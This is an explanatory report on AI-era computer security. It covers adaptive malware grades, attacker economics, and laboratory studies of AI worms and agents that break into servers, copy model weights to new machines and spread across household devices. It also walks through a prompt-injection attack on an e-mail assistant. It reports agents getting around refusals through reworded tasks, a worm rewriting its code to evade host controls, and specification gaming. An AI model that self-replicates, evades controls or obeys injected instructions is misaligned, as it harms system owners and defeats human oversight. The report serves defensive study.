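# Security for Advanced AI Systems: Adaptive Malware, New Attack Surfaces and Why Firms Underinvest

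## How advanced AI changes what security has to protect against

Computer security means keeping computers, networks and the information on them under the control of the people entitled to them. Most of the work is fixing flaws before someone exploits them, limiting what each user and program can access, and detecting break-ins early. Defenders developed these practices when attackers were human and software did only what its programmers had written. Neither condition holds well for AI models that write code and operate other software.

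### The vocabulary

Malware is software written to damage a computer, steal from it or control it without the owner's consent. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without a person directing each step. To get in, an attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the system, and an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the weakness to gain access or control. A vulnerability can be a programming error, but it can also be a password that someone uses for several services or a badly configured database. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, gave the last two examples in an interview that The Standard published in 2026.

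A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw with no fix available yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair it. An n-day is a flaw that has been disclosed but not yet repaired everywhere. N-days account for much of the damage because people install patches late and because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, describes how attackers compare the code before and after an update to work out what the update fixed. Anyone who has not installed the update is then easier to attack.

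Two further terms help defenders decide where to focus. A threat model describes who might attack, what they can do and what must be protected. A bakery and a central bank can run the same accounting software and still need very different threat models. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to influence or enter a system. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes the points from which an attacker can extract data.

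Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse a request, limit how often a customer uses the model, or close an account. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that none of these controls work on a copy running on someone else's machine.

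An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks "with little to no human oversight". NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines them as at least one generative model plus the ordinary software (the "scaffolding") that connects it to its tools. NIST's definition is more useful to defenders because it includes the scaffolding, where they can set limits that do not depend on the model's behaviour.

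### Four assumptions of conventional defence

Conventional defence assumes that malicious code is fixed once written, that skilled attackers are scarce, that instructions are separate from data, and that software does not choose its own actions. These assumptions were never quite true, but they were true enough to build defences on. AI makes each of them less reliable in a different way.

Antivirus software that recognises malware by signatures, patterns of code taken from earlier samples, assumes that malicious code stays the same once written. Malware authors were undermining this assumption long before language models. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* (2026) describes the traditional distinction between polymorphic code, which changes only its appearance by encrypting the same contents under different keys, and metamorphic code, which changes its structure by rewriting itself. A language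 model makes such variation easy because it can write a new program each time from a plain description of what the program should do.

Malware with fixed code also has a fixed set of ways into a machine, and defenses that rely on this have come under strain more recently. WannaCry, the 2017 worm, carried its exploits with it, so a machine with the right patch was safe from it. Guan and colleagues contrast such "encoded logic" with "generated logic", in which a model examines each target and composes an attack for it. Patching one flaw then blocks only one of the routes the model might use. The attack still needs a weakness that the model can find, so it can't get into a machine without one.

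**Skilled attackers are scarce.** Most people neglect basic precautions, yet most of them come to no harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper, explains this by the effort that attacks require. Some attacks take almost the same effort whether they reach a thousand people or a hundred million. Others need work on each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and must choose victims worth much more than average. Such victims are rare. By the paper's figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and everybody else is not worth the effort of an individual attack. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* makes the more general point that many technically possible attacks are not economically feasible.

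Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the attacker's reckoning into a formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit earns an attacker $2 per victim. Against a program with 10 million users, it brings in $20 million, far more than even a $500,000 development cost. Against a program with 10,000 users, it brings in $20,000. The obscure program is easier to break, but not a thousand times easier. If the exploit costs $50,000 to develop, the attacker would lose $30,000 and so leaves the program alone. If an AI model cuts that cost to $5,000, the same attack makes a $15,000 profit, and obscurity no longer protects the program.

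AI can also change the profit per victim. A criminal who pays a skilled person $200 to read one victim's files, hoping to find something worth $50, loses money. If a model reads them for $1, the criminal gains $49 and can do the same on every machine. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers could previously target a few victims thoroughly or many superficially, but not both, and they expect language models to loosen that constraint. Attacks can remain profitable even if the models are unreliable. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that did not exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the takings. Papernot concludes in The Standard that the corner coffee shop and the old laptop in the basement become worth attacking, if only as a place from which to attack something better.

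The argument is limited to criminals who want money. Carlini and colleagues thought that states with large teams of experts would gain little, since models could not yet match those experts. They were judging the models of early 2025, and this part of their argument is the most likely to be out of date. The formula also leaves out the defender's costs, which the same models can lower.

**Instructions are separate from data.** In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form that asks for something else, such as a name. If the website inserts that text directly into a query, the database may execute the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command.

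Language models lack the boundary between instructions and data that databases can use to prevent SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is to work on as one run of text, and it predicts what comes next from all of it. A recruiter's system that scores CVs can therefore treat a hidden line in a CV as an order to approve the candidate, an attack called prompt injection. Similarly, if an agent reads e-mail from strangers, every incoming message is part of its attack surface. Developers can train a model to give less weight to such instructions, and they can mark which text is data, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C thinks models may never have a firm boundary between instructions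 and data, and he advises designers to limit what a manipulated model could do.

**Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent chooses its own actions, which makes its access harder to limit.** When an ordinary program does something unexpected, a programmer can trace the behavior to a line of code. Defenders rely on this predictability when they apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. They can specify in advance what access a payroll program needs. An agent told to "sort out my travel to Lisbon" might need a browser, a calendar, an inbox and a credit card, and the person setting it up cannot know beforehand in what order or for what purpose it will use them. Each action can be permitted even if nobody wanted the combination. An agent told to remove all conflicts from a calendar, for example, could cancel every meeting. Researchers call this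 specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. Least privilege still applies to agents, but it is harder to put into practice because tight limits on access remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### Three roles for AI

People who worry about "AI and security" are often worrying about different things, and it helps to ask who wanted the harm.

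An AI is the attacker's tool when the attacker intends some harm and uses a model to cause it. This covers a criminal who has a model write an exploit, as well as a worm that runs for weeks while a model composes its attacks. Papernot stresses in The Standard that a human launches even a worm that then spreads by itself.

The AI is the target when an attacker deliberately causes harm by subverting someone else's AI system. The attacker may plant instructions in a web page, corrupt a model's training data, or steal its weights.

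An AI system can also cause harm that nobody wanted, with no attacker involved. In announcing its request for information, NIST described models that may take actions harmful to security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete a shared archive.

NIST separates these concerns in its request. It asks for comments on attacks on models, models with deliberately hidden backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, but expressly excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The remedies also differ. Faster patching helps against attackers who use AI as a tool, but does little about an agent that misreads its task. A company can reduce the risk from its own agents by limiting their access, but it has no control over the models an attacker runs.

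AI can play more than one role in an incident. If an attacker hijacks a company's coding agent and uses it to search the company's network, the agent is both a target and a tool. The defender then has to work out how the attacker's instructions got in and why the agent had so much access.

### Four grades of adaptation

Adaptive malware is malicious software that uses an AI model while it runs to change its code, its commands or its plan of attack. These abilities are very different, but writers often group them together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), for instance, lists software that disguises its own code alongside software that generates new functions on demand, and treats both as a step towards "more autonomous and adaptive malware". A four-grade scale distinguishes these abilities, and a harmless program that sorts holiday photographs into folders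 can illustrate each grade.

- **Grade one: changing the code's appearance.** Each time the photo program copies itself to a new computer, a model rewrites it with different names and a different layout. It sorts the photographs exactly as before. A signature taken from one copy will miss the next, but a defender who watches what the program does will see no difference.
- **Grade two: generating commands on the spot.** The program contains no sorting commands. On each computer it sends a model the request "write commands that put these photographs into folders by year", and it runs whatever comes back. The commands differ from machine to machine, while the request and the order of the steps stay as the programmer set them.
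- **Grade three: revising the plan after observing the target.** The sorting fails because the photographs carry no dates. The model reads the error message, looks through the folder, finds that the file names contain the dates, and uses those instead. No programmer foresaw the problem or wrote the solution.
- **Grade four: passing lessons to later copies.** The program stores a note that this make of camera puts the date in the file name. The next copy, on another computer, begins with that note and gets it right the first time.

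"Self-improving" properly applies only to grade four, where later copies do better because of what earlier copies found out. A grade-three program can be resourceful on one machine and still start from nothing on the next. A program also isn't self-improving if one copy succeeds by luck after a hundred others fail at the same attack, or if its operator installs a better model.

The grades also call for different defences. Defenders can deal with much grade-one malware by watching how it behaves instead of how it looks. Grade-two malware depends on its connection to a model, so a company hosting the model can cut it off, unless the attacker uses an open-weight copy. At grade three, patching a single known flaw no longer stops the spread. At grade four, knowledge of a recent attack starts to lose value on its own.

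### Three claims, and what could support them

The first claim is that adaptive malware and AI agents change what defenders must prepare for, but that change could be small or large. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who told reporters that attackers mostly target known, unrepaired flaws, only much faster and at greater scale. On that view, the same precautions still apply, but defenders have less time to carry them out. A worm at grade three would be a bigger change, because nobody could list in advance the flaws it would use.

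The claim of underinvestment is that private firms spend less on security than society needs. A firm may spend less than its own interest requires because it misjudges the danger. It may also spend what is sensible for itself but leave other people exposed, because part of the damage from a break-in falls on them, as happened when the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017. Better information might correct the misjudgement, but it would not lead a firm that has judged its own interest correctly to spend more. Papernot's remark in The Standard that "a lot more can be invested" is compatible with either explanation but does not by itself establish one, because firms can always spend more, whether or not the next dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm.

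The remaining claim is that AI deployments cannot be trusted without further defensive investment. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that agents bring novel threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that established practices need adapting. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, and their agreement that practices must change does not show how much money the change requires. Trust also depends on the task, since an agent that summarises public web pages needs far less protection than one that moves money. The alternative to investing more is not to use a language model at all, and David C says one may be unsuitable where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

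Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true and another false. For example, threats could change a great deal while firms respond adequately, or firms could have underinvested for decades without AI making the problem worse.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it bears on | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Changed threat | An attack works under stated conditions | How often attackers use it, or how it fares against defences absent from the test |
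| Observed attacks | Changed threat | Real attackers use a technique | How much went unnoticed |
| Incident reports | Changed threat; trust in deployments | What an agent did in a particular case | How common such cases are |
| Economic models | Underinvestment | Why a sensible firm might spend too little | The size of the shortfall |
| Data on losses and budgets | Underinvestment | What firms lose and what they spend | What further spending would have prevented |
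| Repair programmes | Trust in deployments | How many flaws an organised effort can remove, and at what cost | How many flaws remain |
| Engineering assessments | Trust in deployments | Which protections a given attacker calls for | Whether those protections hold in use |
| Studies of policy | Underinvestment; trust in deployments | Whether a law or subsidy changed what firms did | Whether it would do the same for AI |

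Much of the evidence on attacks and incidents comes from companies that develop AI or sell security, and outsiders can rarely check it. Papernot complains in The Standard that researchers learn only what AI developers are willing to release, and he wants governments to require reporting of security incidents.

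## Laboratory tests of malware that plans its own attacks and copies itself

A worm that plans its own attacks has to find a flaw in a machine it has never encountered, use the flaw to take control, install a working copy of itself, and keep a language model running somewhere to do the planning. If any step fails, the worm stops spreading along that path. Three research groups tested these steps in 2026 on machines they had set up for the purpose.

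Guan and colleagues released a worm into a simulated company network and let it run for a week at a time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports Palisade Research's tests of whether a model could break into a server and copy an entire language model onto it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on whether cheap household devices could host a self-replicating model. In all three projects the AI is the attacker's tool, whereas it is the target of worms that spread as text between AI assistants.

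### Getting into unfamiliar machines

Guan and colleagues built a network of 33 virtual machines, simulated computers that run as software on a larger one. The network included servers, workstations and small connected devices, with Linux and Windows versions going back to 2008. The researchers planted at least one flaw on each machine. Some flaws were well-known programming errors, including the one WannaCry used, and others were careless mistakes, such as an unchanged default password.

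The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. Its planning was done by an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to fit on a single GPU, the kind of processor that usually runs language models. The researchers did not retrain the model, and nobody intervened once a run had begun. They did 15 runs of seven days each.

On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and had copies running on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the 33-machine network. The longest chains ran to seven generations, with copies seven steps from the start still working. Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the share of identified flaws that the worm exploited.

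Single attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The model found the right flaw in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of attempts at exploitation succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, it had picked a suitable technique but written faulty code. The worm compensated by trying again, often from a different copy. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. In practice the chance varied between machines, and an average run ended with about ten of them still outside the worm's control.

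Three of the targets had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, too late to be in the model's training data. The worm looked up the flaws in published material that the researchers had made available to it, which included instructions for exploiting two of them. It gained full control of these targets in 41 of 67 attempts. The success rate ranged from 13 of 27 on a machine running Marimo, a programming notebook, to 15 of 17 on one with a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag.

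The worm discovered none of these flaws, which were n-days, meaning they had already been publicly disclosed. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could start using a new flaw within hours of its disclosure, before most owners have installed the patch. Their experiment supports the claim that the worm can use disclosed information, but it did not test whether the worm could act before people installed patches in real time.

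The planted flaws are the most serious objection to the headline numbers. Every machine in the network had a way in, and every machine could reach every other. For a worm to keep growing, each copy has to produce, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it:

new copies per copy = machines examined × share with a usable flaw × chance of success

Suppose each copy of the worm attacks ten machines before it is removed and has a 62% chance of infecting each vulnerable one, a generous estimate because the laboratory figure includes repeated attempts. Each copy then produces an average of 6.2 new copies if all ten machines are vulnerable. If only one machine in twenty is vulnerable, the average falls to 0.31, and the worm dies out because each copy fails to replace itself.

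Guan and colleagues accept that the density of flaws was artificial. They reply that this limits how mature their prototype is, but doesn't undermine the core finding that generated attacks, self-copying and stolen computing can combine into a process that sustains itself. That seems right as a claim about what is possible. But whether such a worm would spread in a real network depends on the share of machines that are vulnerable, and the experiment can't show this because it fixed the share at 100%. Guan and colleagues point out that bad configuration and old software remain common in corporate networks, so the real share is not negligible.

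Air and colleagues made the break-in even easier. Each of their targets ran one web application with one simple flaw, and the application held login details for the whole server. They also told the agent which server to attack. They answer that their contribution is the copying after a break-in, and that other work already shows agents getting better at hacking. They concede that finding reachable, exploitable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

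### Installing a copy that works

An AI worm must copy its program, as a conventional worm does, and also give each copy access to a model, either by copying the model too or by sending queries to a machine that already runs one. In Guan and colleagues' network, copies on machines without a GPU used a model on another machine. Once the worm controlled a machine, it got a copy running 88% of the time. The model kept making errors when it installed software, so the researchers helped by writing tools for the routine parts and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong.

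The researchers had 30 GPUs for all their parallel experiments. In the 15 long runs, a shared pool ran the model for every copy of the worm, whichever machine the copy had taken over, so these runs did not test the theft of computing power. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the targets, the worm installed the model and started a copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The evidence for a self-sustaining worm therefore combines results from separate experiments. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the pool may have made the worm seem to spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with a single suitable machine.

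Air and colleagues tested whether an agent on one machine could break into a second and copy a whole language model to it, along with the software around it, up to about 119 gigabytes in total. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. They tested several versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models had no access to their own weights and copied the largest Qwen model instead, so only the Qwen runs are evidence of a model copying itself.

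Some models refused the task in many runs. Air and colleagues leave those runs out of their success rates, which makes sense for measuring ability. Including them gives a better idea of how often an attacker who did nothing to get around refusals would succeed.

| Model (release date of closed models) | All runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
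| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
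| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's went from 0% to 33% in seven months. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this increase the new part of the result.

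The jump came from better installation skills rather than better hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it obtained the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. The installation is long and tedious, the sort of work that system administrators do every day, so training a model to be a better administrator will also improve this skill, whether or not anyone intends it.

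The comparison between open and closed models is less reliable. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, matches GPT-5.4 because both succeeded in a third of their runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 22% to 47% for the Qwen model and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The two models also had different supporting software, and the Qwen model could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory.

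In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute split self-replication into 86 tasks, called RepliBench, covering how an agent might obtain resources, get hold of model weights, install them on new machines and stay there. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though they managed many of the parts. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Air and colleagues cite a later report by the same institute, in which scores for replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These scores are for separate tasks. The 2026 experiments joined the tasks together, which lets errors compound because each step depends on the one before.

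Success rates also multiply along a chain of copies. In most of their chain experiments, Air and colleagues saved a machine that an agent had taken over, then restarted from it against a new target. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets also differed. They ran one chain without saved machines, in which Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. If each step had the 33% success rate measured on the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. The run proves that such a chain is possible but is little evidence of how often one would succeed. A worm can also retry failed attacks. For the number of copies to grow on average, each copy needs four attempts at a 33%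 success rate and 17 at 6%.

Anthropic's copying test used eight simulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the sequence on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test could complete it unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. Llama 3.1 8B could not have continued the spread on its own.

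GLM-5.2 also did not have to break into the devices. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the researchers acknowledge that they made the hacking step easy by leaving the devices without password protection. Zhou and Freeman call their evaluations simplified. The missing passwords are not entirely unrealistic, since many of the least secure household devices are open to the internet or still use their factory password. But without passwords, the test measured installation and coordination and involved almost no hacking.

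### What an extra victim costs the attacker

The marginal cost of an attack is what the attacker pays to compromise one more machine. Carlini and colleagues' formula subtracts this cost from the profit per victim.

Each new infection by an ordinary worm costs the attacker almost nothing, because infected machines infect others. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm can adapt to each target and still keep the cost that low, because the victims' machines run the model.

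Even a small computing cost can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose an attacker earns $2 per victim and needs $5 of rented computing to plan each attack. The attacker loses $3 per victim, or $3 million on a million victims. On stolen computers, the same attack earns $2 million, less the cost of preparing it.

Prices in the Palisade study suggest that the example is about the right size. A GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If a third of attempts succeed and failures take as long as successes, each new copy costs between $1.50 and $6. That is negligible to an attacker who expects a large ransom from a hospital. But free computing makes it worthwhile to attack people who would yield only a few dollars each, which used to cost more than it earned.

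The zero cost includes only computing. An attacker would still have to build the worm, which took a team of researchers, and then make money from the infected machines without getting caught.

Because the worm uses no commercial provider, defenders can't stop it by having a company close its account. Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided commercial accounts to show that their worm didn't need any. The models that such a worm could use are also improving. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models on tests of cyber investigation and of finding flaws. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safety controls.

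Refusals built into an open model are a weak barrier. The largest Qwen model refused in 62% of runs at the first step of the Palisade chain, none at the second and 78% at the third. Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently could get around the refusals, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can train them away.

A worm could also steal the passwords or access keys of people who pay for commercial AI, and run on their accounts. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes this variant, which Anthropic's researchers also consider a threat. The attacker would get a stronger model, and the worm would not have to transfer many gigabytes. However, the AI companies could cut off its access, which nobody can do when the worm runs its own model.

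### Televisions instead of data centres

A worm that brings its own model needs machines that can run the model. Air and colleagues note that few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs, and only five of the 33 machines in the simulated company network counted as GPU machines. This scarcity is currently an unintended defence. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether cheap hardware could replace GPUs.

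They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them. The model they had picked, Gemma4-26B-A4B, was too large for the 4 gigabytes of memory in each box, so they split the model across the boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. The worm in the company network queried the model hundreds of times for each target. If an attack took 300 answers of 500 tokens each, the 15 boxes would need almost four and a half days for one victim. This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a worm would take days to double in number.

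Even if it doubled only once every three days, a worm that began on one device would infect more than two million in about nine weeks, provided it kept finding victims and nobody removed it. It is doubtful that real growth would follow this curve. In the simulated company network, the number of copies at first rose by a roughly constant amount per day, then more slowly as the worm ran out of machines that were easy to infect. A network of 33 machines is too small to settle the question, but the result does not support assuming steady doubling.

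Anthropic's researchers offer Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, as a precedent. Most of the devices were off-brand TV boxes. If every 15 boxes ran one copy of the model from the experiment, two million boxes could in principle run more than 130,000 copies. These would run more slowly than in the laboratory, because boxes in different homes have to exchange data over the internet. Kimwolf shows that an attacker can take over millions of cheap devices, but it did not run models on them, so it is not evidence of whether an AI worm would manage the same.

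Ordinary malware already does very well on these devices, but Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI model could work out unfamiliar ones by itself. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set itself up to run on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The types included small developer boards, Apple computers, servers and specialised AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A conventional worm's developer would have to prepare for each type in advance.

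Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps, but make mistakes when they have to do all of them in order. GLM-5.2 can do them in order, but it takes up more than a terabyte, enough to fill the memory of over 250 TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's present level by the end of 2026.

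The Palisade results give that projection some support. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copy in the 25 runs where it did not refuse, while its successor of the same size produced four in 31. But the projection is for a simplified test, and a small model that reached that level would only have shown that it can spread among unprotected devices in a laboratory. Outside it, the model would still have to deal with passwords, home routers and owners who unplug a device that stops working properly.

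### Whether the copies learn

All three projects showed grade-three behaviour, in which a program revises its plan after observing the target. The company-network worm examined each machine, inferred its weaknesses and changed course when an attack failed. The agents in the Palisade study found each server's flaw without being told what it was. Anthropic's hardware tests are also grade three, because the model had to adjust the installation to each type of machine. The test with eight Android devices required less revision, because all of them ran the same version of the system and had the same entry point open.

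Grade four requires later copies to do better because of what earlier ones found out. The company-network worm did this to a small extent. Copies shared the passwords they discovered and told new copies which machines remained, so a copy could log in with a password that another had just found. But a password from one network is useless in the next, and Guan and colleagues did not design the worm to improve itself. The seven generations of copies show how far the worm spread, but the seventh was not necessarily better at its work than the first.

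On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code to get around controls on its host machine, although nobody had instructed it to. The researchers had put the barriers that confined it outside the virtual machines, where it could not reach them. These episodes are a good reason not to rely on any safety limit built into such a program. They are not evidence of self-improvement, because nobody showed that the rewrites made later copies work better.

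The model did not learn from one copy to the next in the Palisade chains. Each copy received the same weights and instructions as the one before.

Anthropic's researchers had an agent try to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware and then pass notes about its attempts to a new agent. Kumari's *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* reports a success rate of 45% for the first generation of agents and at least 61% for later ones. Scripps News puts the best later result at 84%.

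This counts as self-improvement under the definition of grade four, but only for the one skill that the test covered. Later agents did better, which the notes can explain, because an agent that knows what its predecessor tried can avoid repeating the mistake. Such notes help most with the task they describe, and they probably can't supply an ability that the agent reading them lacks.

The 84% figure refers only to setting up a model on a machine. The agents in that test were not spreading from device to device. A worm would reach grade four only if its notes travelled with the copies and raised the rate at which they take over new targets, which no experiment here measured.

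### Defenders who were not there

None of the simulated companies had a security team. Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus software, no active firewall and no software to detect suspicious behaviour. The Palisade targets lacked the usual protections of a web server, including limits on repeated requests. The success rates therefore describe attacks on machines without active defences.

The tests also left out things a real attacker might do. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding because they did not want to build something a criminal could use. It left obvious traces, such as unusual connections and the same password on many machines. The researchers warn defenders not to count on such traces, since an attacker could have the model reason about how to hide.

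That reply is plausible but untested. Hiding is another task the model can fail at, and a clumsy attempt to delete records can itself set off an alarm. The worm's code often failed even on machines with no alarms. Hiding also takes time. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers see a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours the defender, because an AI worm must copy gigabytes of model to each device it infects and the infected machines exchange unusual traffic.

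Air and colleagues are less confident about detection. Their agents moved the model by several methods and set up each copy differently, so there was no single pattern to search for. Companies that work with AI also transfer large models and start new ones every day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to notice an intrusion, whereas each replication in their tests took an hour at most. The worm in the company network reached half the machines in about five days, which is slow for a worm but still faster than the median company would notice. However, the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, many of them by people who tried to avoid detection, so companies might notice a worm that moves 119 gigabytes at a time sooner.

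Guan and colleagues recommend some old remedies, including dividing a network so that one compromised machine can reach only a few others, and checking every access request, even those from inside the network. Both would reduce the number of machines a copy can examine, and therefore the number of new copies. The researchers call their own network a worst case because it had neither. Repeating the experiment on a divided network with ordinary monitoring would be more useful to defenders than repeating it with a better model.

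Household devices are harder to protect. Nobody watches the traffic of a TV box, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Scripps News that owners often can't patch such devices. He said the way to fix a home router is to throw it away and buy another.

In 2025, the research group GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about the damage AI-enabled worms could do. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports how their estimates changed if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write exploits of the highest quality. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage, about the scale of NotPetya, in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

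The survey was a pilot, and its respondents had an interim version of GovAI's own report as background, so the numbers are rough. They also depend on a condition that the laboratory worms did not meet. Those worms used simple flaws, published flaws or unprotected entry points, and even the best small model got much of its code wrong.

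## Laboratory tests of attacks on AI models and agents

An attacker who can't break into a computer may still be able to control the AI agent that runs on it, because the agent reads e-mail, web pages and documents from strangers. For the attacks in this section, the attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it or where a developer will collect it as training data. They don't require a weakness in a machine's software or settings, as the worms in the previous section did.

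### How a message becomes a command

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, illustrate prompt injection with an e-mail assistant. The attack has four steps:

1. A user asks the assistant whether any urgent e-mail has arrived. The model receives the request along with the operator's instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model calls the tool that fetches e-mail, and the software around the model adds the messages to the text it is working on. One of them is a fake marketing e-mail that contains the attacker's instructions.
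3. The model works out its next action from all of this text. If it follows the attacker's instructions, it marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.
4. The user reads an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The attacker never had access to the mailbox. The assistant did, and it took only actions that it had permission to take.

Step three is possible because, as David C explained, a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Developers can mark the e-mail as untrusted, but the mark is only more text, and the model has at best learned a tendency to follow it. Wording alone also doesn't determine whether a message is an instruction. "Please send the figures by Friday" is information if the user wanted a summary, but a task if the user told the assistant to deal with the inbox.

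Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Because SQL has a strict grammar, the database can settle the command's structure before it reads the text, so the text can't change it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that better recognition of malicious input had not solved SQL injection. Ordinary language has no such grammar for a parser to use. They cite measurements in which neither careful prompting nor further training reliably got models to separate instructions from data.

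### What repeated attempts add up to

An injection that works 1% of the time sounds like a minor problem. But if an attacker makes 100 attempts, and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are rarely independent. A message that failed once will often fail again for the same reason, and a defender who notices the first ten attempts may block the rest. Targets also differ. If half of them are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure has a higher chance of success.

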